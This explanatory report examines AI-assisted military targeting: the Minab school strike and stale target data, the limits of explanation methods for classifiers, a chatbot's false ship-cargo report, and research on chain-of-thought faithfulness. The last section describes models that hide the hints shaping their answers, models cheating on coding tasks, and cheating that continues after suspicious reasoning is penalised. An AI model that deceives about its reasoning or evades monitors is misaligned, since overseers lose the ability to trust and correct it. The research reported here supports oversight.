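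The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Iran school strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary inquiry had concluded by 11 March that the United States was responsible. An investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic, still described the causes as undisclosed. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within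 30 days of completing it, but that period doesn't start while officials describe the investigation as ongoing.

#### The old record and the note

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, the Los Angeles Times reports. The old entry in the main US target database was not updated.

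Targeting officials reportedly used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, a claim that NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* attributes to the New York Times. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image, because a seven-year-old picture would date from about 2019, after the play markings appeared. The military's images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown the building without any detail that the officials recognised as a sign of a school.

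The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 recorded it in the unconnected system, and target developers never learned that the building was a school. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years late.

#### The warnings that commanders bypassed

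The Pentagon's software warned users that some records were old. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that the target-development platform displayed alerts telling users to re-verify the information, and that senior commanders set them aside. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

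Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts didn't have time to update all of it, and they began with mobile and higher-threat sites. This order makes sense for protecting one's own forces, because a missile launcher may have moved since yesterday. But a building's use can change even though its location doesn't, and old records are poor at showing that.

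#### Maven and the expectation that it would notice

The site's old classification went into Maven along with those of other potential targets, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Planners used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* reports that they reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets within a few days.

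Bloomberg's reporters could not establish why some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Palantir denies that this was its job and says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract.

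It is also unclear how this expectation fits with CNN's account. If the target-development platform displayed warnings, nobody should have needed Maven to supply them. Different people may have used different screens, and those working in Maven may have taken the absence of a flag to mean that somebody had checked. A reasoning chain would have to distinguish "checked, no problem found" from "not checked", which look the same if the software displays only problems.

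#### Whether humans or AI were to blame

According to Military Times, the former military officials who told Albergotti that humans were to blame pointed to stale data that people had curated and fed to Maven. Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone company director, had no inside knowledge but told the outlet he thought the main problem was how close the school was to a military object. Later reports make his explanation unlikely, because they describe the school site itself as a recommended target. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

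The former officials are right about where the error began. Nothing published so far shows that one of Maven's models misjudged the site. But the software can contribute to an error that started elsewhere, and officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Maven also cut hours of work to minutes, which left less time for someone to ask about the fence.

Staff cuts removed another check. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site, the Los Angeles Times reports, though such reviews had become routine. The cuts also stopped one office's work on updating the Pentagon's no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime and concluded that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not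 binding, Hindustan Times notes.

### What a reasoning chain would have shown at Minab

A chain of reasoning compiled from the main database would have been short. The claim that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility rested on an old classification and, reportedly, a seven-year-old image. The main assumption was that nothing had changed since. An honest author would have written "any recent image" under "missing", and would have listed "signs of civilian use", which one current photograph could have shown, under "what would reverse the conclusion".

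The New Indian Express reported that confidence in the classification stayed high as the target passed from intelligence staff to imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. In ICD 203's terms, it should have been low at every stage because the evidence was so old. Each reviewer may have treated the earlier approvals as further evidence, but if everyone consults the same record, their approvals are not independent. Five reviewers who each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an error will all miss it about 3% of the time, whereas five who all rely on the record that contains the error will miss it every time.

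The chain could not have shown the analyst's 2019 note, which was stored in a separate tool. Software that searched only the main database, MIDB, would have written "none" under contrary evidence, which could have reassured a reader more than a blank. If the entry had been "none in MIDB; other systems not searched", a reader who knew about the separate tool might have asked somebody to look there. But to find the note reliably, the Pentagon would have had to connect the two systems.

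A chain compiled days earlier also could not have shown who was in the building that morning. The Associated Press reports that teachers phoned parents to collect their children after hearing that bombs had begun to fall on Tehran. Hundreds of pupils are thought to have been inside when the news arrived. A commander would have needed live surveillance to see this. But Saturday is a normal school day in Iran, so an analyst who knew the building was a school could have expected children there.

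The warnings showed commanders one part of such a chain, the age of the evidence, and the strike went ahead anyway. One reason may be that so many records were old. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets have the same warning and ten of the 600 are mistakes. A commander who takes every warning seriously has to re-examine all 600 to find the ten, and the warning doesn't help in choosing where to start. An automatic comparison of old and new images might reduce the 600 to the few dozen where a new wall or entrance has appeared. The analyst could then use a chain to see what to look for at each one.

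A warning also has no effect if users can freely dismiss it, and the same is true of a chain of reasoning. Commanders who were willing to approve a target despite a notice that its record was out of date might also have approved it with nine rows of reasons. A rule would have changed their options. For instance, the platform could block a target from moving forward until someone has made the check that could reverse the conclusion, or a named commander has recorded a reason for skipping it.

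Such a rule would slow an attack down. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a delay might have led to American deaths. That is a good reason to hit a missile battery quickly, but a weaker one for a building on the edge of a base when nobody had confirmed the building's military function for years. The rule would still let a commander proceed, provided the decision was recorded.

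Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly added tools to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. One person familiar with the work, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg that the tools have already caught some anomalies, but the account includes no figures. The tools could help find contradictions in the data Maven receives, but they can't find a note in a system that Maven isn't connected to.

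### Evidence the operator is not cleared to see

Some of the best evidence about a target comes from agents or interception methods that intelligence agencies protect. An analyst or legal adviser may therefore be cleared to read the conclusion but not to know its source. According to the Los Angeles Times, Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, so a recommendation could easily mix open and restricted material without its user knowing.

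A chain can include the details an operator needs to check the reasoning while still protecting the source. For example, it can cite "a person with direct access to Building 27, whose previous reports proved accurate," who saw drones there on 10 May, without naming anyone. US agencies already write versions of reports for readers with lower clearances and place them below a "tear line" in the document. If even a summary would reveal too much, the chain should at least show that a restricted item exists and what the conclusion would be without it. If the remaining evidence doesn't support a strike, someone who can see the restricted item should make the decision.

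Establishing that two secret sources are independent is harder, because someone has to know who both of them are. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US analysts received nearly a hundred reports from an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him directly. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that virtually all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants had come from him, and that he had made it up.

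One remedy is for a reviewer with clearance for all the sources to check them for overlap and sign the result. The operator then has to trust the reviewer on that step of the reasoning. This is worse than being able to check it, but an investigator can later ask the reviewer what the assurance was based on.

### Records for later review

After a strike, investigators can use the chain of reasoning behind a recommendation only if the system saved it as it stood at the moment of approval. Analysts later correct databases, developers retrain models, and people who know the outcome tend to remember their reasons differently. The record therefore has to include the versions of the data and software, the warnings on each person's screen, and who overrode a warning and why.

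For Minab, such a record would settle several questions that remain open in public, including whether staff in Maven could see the warnings in the target-development platform and whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but that nobody has confirmed whether it took place.

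Someone also has to be allowed to read the record. Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have learned from them. The military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages, ending with a full review of the intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency. As of early July, nobody had ordered that review. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace it and the two could not run at the same time, but another source said they could have. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

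Central Command carried out the Minab strike, commissioned the investigation and then kept the findings for review. The records would be safer with a body outside the command. People will also write more defensively if every doubt they record could be used against them. The US Air Force deals with this after aircraft crashes by holding two investigations: a safety inquiry that can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate legal one whose report it can publish. An army could do the same after a mistaken strike, so that other analysts learn within days what went wrong, even if deciding on punishment takes longer.

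## Why image classifiers and multi-sensor systems are hard to explain

An investigator with a complete record of a strike could rerun the program that proposed the target and get the same label without learning what in the picture produced it. Finding that out would take a model explanation. For image classifiers, these explanations are hard to produce and harder still to verify, even for engineers who can read every number inside the program.

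### Why a network's weights are not reasons

Most modern image classifiers are neural networks. A picture enters the network as a list of pixel values. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those values by its own numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and the last layer produces one raw number for each category. During training, software adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, until the network labels most of the training pictures correctly.

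A weight of 0.37 in a middle layer of an image classifier is used in the calculation for launchers, tractors and schools alike, and its effect on each depends on the weights around it. An engineer could swap two units in a layer, along with their connections, without changing any output. Nobody can check a single weight against facts about the target the way an analyst can check whether a date or a translation is right.

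*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to standard training, which optimises models for correct predictions. It doesn't require the quantities inside a model to match things a person could name. The paper is about language models, but developers train image classifiers with the same kind of goal.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, formulated a programme on this problem in 2015 and funded four years of research from 2017, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. They concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had listed what users would want to know, including why a system did something, why it didn't do something else, and when it fails. Most methods researchers now use address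 the first two of these, but developers still have to test a system to find out when it fails.

### Heatmaps

Many of these methods perform attribution, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines as splitting a single prediction into a contribution from each input feature. For an image, the features are pixels or regions, and the result is usually a heatmap laid over the image.

The simplest heatmap uses gradients. For each pixel x, software calculates how quickly the label's raw number F would change if the pixel became slightly brighter:

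M(x) = |∂F/∂x|

A gradient heatmap shows only the effect of tiny changes. For example, a classifier's raw score for "launcher" might rise with the visible length of a tube, reach 1 at one metre and then stay there. If the tube is two metres long, making it slightly longer or shorter doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and the tube is dark on the heatmap. Yet removing the tube would reduce the score to 0.

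Integrated gradients, a later method, deals with this by starting from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real picture:

(x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x dα

In the example, this gives the tube its full contribution of 1 when the baseline is no tube. But the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, x − x′ is zero for every black pixel, so a black vehicle gets no credit however much the network relied on it.

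Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, which contains many small maps, each showing how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. It weights every map by its average gradient, adds the maps together and discards negative values. The result is a smooth patch of colour, easy to read but too coarse to separate a gun from the deck around it. Discarding the negative values also removes any evidence against the label.

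Vision transformers, a newer type of network, divide a picture into patches and calculate "attention" weights that control how much each patch draws on the others. Developers often display these weights as an explanation because they are already available. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cautions that the weights only partly show how information flows through the network and don't necessarily show how important each patch is to the result.

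### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model with n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's score when only the features in set S are present, and the sum covers every set that leaves out feature i. The formula averages how much the score changes when feature i is added, over every order in which the features could be added.

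Suppose a program scores sites on two features, a fence and army lorries:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Fence only | 0.30 |
| Lorries only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The fence adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.30. The lorries add 0.40 or 0.60, for an average of 0.50. The two contributions sum to 0.80, the difference between 0.90 and 0.10.

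The averaging hides how the features work together. In the walled compound example, either the old database entry or the report copied from it is enough to raise the score from 0.10 to 0.90. Each item adds 0.80 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.40. An operator would see two equal bars on a chart and might well take them for two independent sources.

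Developers have to decide what to substitute for a missing feature. They usually use values from other cases, which can create combinations that never occur in reality. The number of possible feature sets doubles with each added feature, so the widely used SHAP software estimates each feature's contribution from a sample of these sets and, for images, covers up groups of pixels.

### Counterfactuals, similar examples and concepts

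Counterfactual explanations work well for a table of facts about a person, such as occupation and marital status. With a picture, the smallest change that alters the label is often a faint pattern of noise that people can't see. Such a counterfactual describes the network accurately but is useless to an analyst. Developers can restrict the search to realistic edits, such as replacing a launch tube with an empty truck bed, but the image generator that makes the edit may also change other details.

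Explanations that show similar training examples are easier to understand. Software compares the network's internal numbers for the new picture with those for the training pictures and displays the closest matches. If the new picture shows a crane in the desert and the matches show three launchers in the desert, an analyst may notice at once that the network has mistaken the crane for a launcher. The display doesn't show which shared property mattered, the long arm or the sand, or whether the training pictures were labeled correctly. Another method, influence functions, estimates how the output would change if a particular picture had been missing from the training data.

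Concept-based methods explain a classifier's output in terms that people choose. For example, developers collect pictures with and without a gun barrel and find the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two groups. They then measure how much the score for "tank" rises as they push the numbers in that direction. But the direction may reflect something else that appeared with the barrels in those pictures, and the method can't reveal a concept nobody thought to test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that concept probes and influence functions can work but aren't guaranteed to, because developers didn't train the model to support them.

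### The fishing boat with a harpoon

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German military sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a case in which a heatmap helps.

In one scenario, an officer on a submarine scans the surface through a camera mast. Software detects three vessels, labels two of them civilian and can't classify the third. It warns that a wrong choice could endanger the submarine or civilians. The officer opens a view with one heatmap per label, sees that the bow was important for the "military" label, and zooms in to find a whaling harpoon there. The officer concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat on a collision course and orders the submarine to dive.

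HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer ran a real classifier on a photograph of a whaling ship, although the officer and the screens are illustrative. The classifier's top two labels were "training ship" at 28% and "patrol boat" at 20%. The white paper treats "training ship" as a more or less civilian label, although many training ships belong to navies. The heatmaps came from RISE, which covers random parts of the picture many times, runs the classifier on each version, and highlights the parts that tend to be visible when the score is high. The harpoon had raised the military score, and the rigging had raised the civilian one. RISE doesn't need access to the network's internals, so an army could use it on a supplier's closed model.

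This shows that the method can produce a useful heatmap, but not how often, because the authors chose the picture and report no test with officers. The heatmap directed the officer to the bow, but a patrol boat with a gun there could produce much the same heatmap, and it took a person who knew what a harpoon looks like to tell the difference. The officer looked at the heatmap because the scores were low enough to trigger a warning. There would have been no warning if the classifier had given "patrol boat" a confidence score of 90%, as the US Air Force's program did for targets it mostly got wrong.

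### Sanity checks

A heatmap that highlights a harpoon looks convincing even though it might highlight any sharp object on a ship. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. In a second test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

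Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps did not change as the researchers randomised the network's weights, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. They would probably outline the harpoon whether or not the classifier had used it. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, so nobody could have spotted the problem by eye, even though the positive and negative contributions no longer matched the originals.

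Researchers still disagree about the details of these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) notes that guided backpropagation passes a reformulated version in which each picture combines several objects. Passing shows only that a heatmap depends on what the network learned, not that it represents this correctly.

### What attributions can't establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between this output and the baseline output. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's contribution depends only on its own effect.

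The problem appears even with one feature. Suppose two programs rate residents only on how many calls they make to soldiers. Both give Christo 0.70 for his six calls, and both average 0.20 across the town. Completeness then requires both to attribute 0.50 to the calls. A seventh call would raise his rating in the first program but lower it in the second, which gives lower ratings to people who call that often because they are usually traders. An analyst can't tell from the 0.50 which program is in use.

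Bilodeau and colleagues show that flexible models such as neural networks always allow pairs like this. Anyone who relies only on the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours of the model faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. Tossing a coin does equally well. The theorem concerns the worst case, and it doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear.

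Trained networks might behave better than the worst case, so the researchers also ran experiments on eight datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, so a heatmap might still correctly identify a whole region, such as the harpoon.

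The paper's alternative is to query the model directly. An engineer who wants to know whether the harpoon mattered can cover it and run the classifier again. This method can require many runs. The researchers calculate that, when checking whether a model responds to ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of dependencies with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly.

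### When methods or models disagree

Different methods of explaining the same model may give different answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. On images, the correlation between two gradient methods' rankings of the pixels was 0.001, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.90 for LIME and KernelSHAP, which both cover up whole regions of the image. Their agreement is limited evidence that either is right, because methods that work in similar ways can make the same mistakes. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

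The explanation method that tests best on one image classifier may not be the best for its replacement. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from older network types did not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored highest at placing their brightest point inside a box around the object, but testing against the object's exact outline showed that much of this advantage came from the box test being too easy. An army that replaces its classifier should therefore retest its explanation method.

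Multi-sensor systems are also hard to explain because their inputs overlap. A lorry with a hot engine appears on both radar and infrared, and a program can learn to rely on either. Two versions trained on the same data might be equally accurate, with one using mostly radar and the other mostly infrared. If one version replaced the other, the operator would see the explanation change from "mainly radar" to "mainly infrared" for the same kind of target, even if each version's ranking of its inputs was correct. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable across equally good models and complete.

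*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes giving credit to groups of features, so radar and infrared could be given a single combined contribution. This avoids dividing the credit between them arbitrarily, but an operator who wants to know whether the two sensors independently confirm the target needs to see their contributions separately.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, urged people who make high-stakes decisions to stop explaining black boxes and use models that are interpretable from the start. She argued that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would be equivalent to it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which.

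The standard objection to insisting on interpretable models is that better-performing models tend to be less explainable, which the Lieber Institute article calls the "performance-explainability tradeoff". If this is right, an army that insists on interpretable models will make more mistakes. Rudin replies that there is often no trade-off when the data are tables of meaningful facts. Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences, which predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in US courts.

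Christo's rating is this kind of problem. A points system might give two points for frequent calls to soldiers, two for sightings near a base and three for living in a certain district. An analyst could see immediately that the district counted most, and a legal adviser could ask to have it removed. Armies have little excuse for rating people with an opaque model unless they have compared it with a simple one. An interpretable model would still inherit any errors in the labels used to train it.

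Rudin's case is weakest for raw imagery, because a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use. Her group built a network that labels a new picture based on how closely its parts resemble parts of training pictures. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network on photographs of birds. If a naval version displayed "patrol boat, because this bow resembles that one" next to a picture of a deck gun, an officer could immediately reject the comparison.

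However, an ordinary neural network calculates the similarity, and its weights are no easier to interpret. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that deliberately added noise, or even JPEG compression artefacts, could lead such a network to match parts that look nothing alike to a person. The approach is promising, but the matches need the same kind of testing as heatmaps.

### How errors build up in a chain of models

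Another option is to use an opaque network to recognise objects, then apply readable rules to the results. In HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer's submarine software, a detector draws boxes around vessels, a classifier labels them, and rules combine each label with the vessel's course, speed and range to predict a collision or an attack.

The white paper gives no error rates, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the software issues 1,000 alerts that a military vessel is about to attack:

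| Stage | What it concludes | Share correct if the earlier stages are correct | Alerts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | There is a vessel in the box | 95% | 950 |
| Classifier | The vessel is military | 80% | 760 |
| Threat rules | It is about to attack | 90% | 684 |

Only 68% of the alerts are correct, but the officer sees 0.90 if the screen shows the last stage's confidence. Bad conditions can also affect every stage at once. If fog reduced the three rates to 80%, 60% and 80%, only 38.4% of the alerts would be correct.

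The last stage is the easiest to explain. The software can accurately report that the rules predicted an attack because a military vessel was close and heading towards the submarine. But the label "military vessel" is an input to the rules. Of the 316 false alerts, the rules caused 76, while the other 240 began with a box drawn around a wave or a wrong label on a civilian boat. An explanation of the rules doesn't cover how the software produced the box or the label.

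Explaining each stage separately would help, but errors also arise between stages. If the detector's box cuts off a vessel's bow, the classifier's heatmap covers only the rest of the vessel, and the officer can't tell from it that the box left out a harpoon. In a multi-sensor system, another program has to match radar tracks to vessels in the image. If it attaches a warship's track to a fishing boat, the speed and course shown for the fishing boat are accurate measurements of the warship. A vessel that the detector misses has no label or heatmap.

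HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer acknowledge that making the combination of stages transparent is "highly challenging". Their screen includes a partial solution, which runs the threat rules once for each possible label. If the vessel is a fishing boat, a collision rule applies, and if it is military, the rules predict an attack. The officer can see that the decision depends on the label, so the boat is worth a closer look.

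Developers could extend this by rerunning the whole chain with a wider box, without the radar track, or without an old database entry, and showing which changes reverse the recommendation. But ten such changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, so in practice someone has to choose which combinations to test.

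## Whether a language model's stated reasons can be relied on

Unlike a heatmap, a language model can put its reasons into words. Given the records on a target, it could fill in every row of a reasoning chain within seconds. But a model generates its reasons in the same way as the rest of its output, so they can be wrong about the target or about how the model reached its answer.

### The Chinese ship

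In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The finding was wrong and had come from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

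Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered where the report had come from and called it off.

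The second use of AI made the first mistake harder to notice. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other". When a report is in the standard format, officers can normally assume that an analyst has done the standard work, but a language model can produce that format even if nobody has done the work.

It isn't clear what made officials change their minds. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* attributes it to the discovery that AI had generated the report. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) says officials went back to the original data and found that the cargo identification didn't fit. Both may be true. If Engadget's account is right, the check might have happened before any aircraft took off had the report disclosed that a chatbot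 was used. In both accounts, nobody had to work out why the chatbot had made the mistake.

The whole account depends on four unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. Other outlets repeated the story without adding independent evidence. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two members of Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the near-miss in a letter to President Trump, but their letter does not confirm it.

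CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the chatbot misread an entry in the manifest or invented one. The claim has also changed in the retelling. The headline of TechRadar's *It almost started a war* refers to nuclear arms on board, while CNN reported components.

If the chatbot had also printed a page of reasoning about the manifest, the analyst might have spotted the error in it or found the conclusion more convincing. Which one would depend partly on whether the printed reasoning matched the process that produced the answer.

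### Planting a hint

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. Models trained to reason write a long chain of thought, often in a separate "thinking" section that the user may not see. The answer may depend on something missing from the text, even though the text reads like a record of the model's working.

Researchers usually test this by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
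2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If the model switches to that option, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint's influence.

The faithfulness rate is the number of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint, divided by the number of influenced answers.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions, and justified their answers with reasons about the subject matter. Across all the kinds of hint tested, accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points on 13 sets of reasoning problems. Of the 426 explanations of biased answers that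 the researchers read, one mentioned the bias.

Those models are long obsolete and had not been trained to reason at length. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test on two models that had, using six kinds of hint. Among answers influenced by a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates at first, but they soon levelled off.

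### A replication on 12 models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint, using 498 questions from two exam-style benchmarks. He excluded one kind from the main comparison because it only reordered the options and rarely worked. The other five led the models to switch to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or about a third. He then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged that the model had relied on the hint. A second method searched for words that suggest such an acknowledgement and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

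| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
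| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Claude's judgment, the models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained very little of the difference, and two models with 32 billion parameters each were almost 25 percentage points apart.

The two hints with the lowest rates have counterparts in targeting. "You chose this before" resembles an old database entry that already classifies a site as military, and the professor resembles a commander whose suspicion the analyst has typed into the prompt. The comparison is loose, since the models were answering exam questions rather than reading intelligence, but it gives analysts a reason to keep hunches out of the prompt.

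Measurements of faithfulness are not very reliable. On the professor hint, the two methods differ by 43 percentage points over the same texts. A chain of thought that mentions the professor in passing and then argues from chemistry contains the keyword, but a reader could reasonably conclude that it gives the chemistry as its reason. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge applied a broader definition. His method also attributes every switch to the hinted option to the hint, although some answers might have changed anyway with a slightly different prompt. If so, the model was right not to mention the hint in those cases, and the true rates are somewhat higher. A figure such as "70% faithful" therefore applies only to a particular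 combination of model, hints and judge, and an army can't assume it holds for its own prompts.

A rougher comparison in the same paper may matter more to operators. A simple keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of thinking sections and 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but it could also be because short answers leave out most of the working. Either way, anyone who sees only the answer may miss the mention of the hint. If a second model then rewrites the answer as a formatted report, the commander reading it is even further from the original working.

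Tests with planted hints may also overstate how common unfaithfulness is in ordinary use. Arcuschin and colleagues used no hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse, and looked for systematic contradictions backed by plausible arguments on both sides. In 2025 they reported rates from 13% for GPT-4o mini down to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking enabled. The test detects only contradictions, so a consistently biased model would pass.

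### Useful without being faithful

A chain of thought can leave out some causes of an answer and still help a reader catch serious problems. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a reader can detect the behaviour they are looking for. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, one model checked another for cheating on programming tasks. It caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the other model's actions.

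This is compatible with the low faithfulness rates. A model can switch from option B to option C without writing out any steps, so a hint can change its answer without being mentioned in the text. But in a task with many steps, the model often has to write down intermediate results to use them. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper published at a machine-learning conference in 2026, found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

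When a language model writes an intelligence report, some of its errors are more likely to be visible in the text than others. If the model calculates from a ship's speed and route that the ship could have called at a certain port, the text will probably include the calculation, along with any mistake in it. But if the words "suspected weapons shipment" in the prompt led the model to read an ambiguous cargo entry as sinister, the text may give that reading without mentioning the prompt's influence.

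An army that wants to use chains of thought both to catch misbehaviour and to explain recommendations needs to test them for each use. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) states this requirement in its title. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents monitorability as something developers can improve after a model's main training. But penalising suspicious reasoning during training is risky because the suspicious text can disappear while the behaviour continues, as the OpenAI experiment of 2025 also showed.

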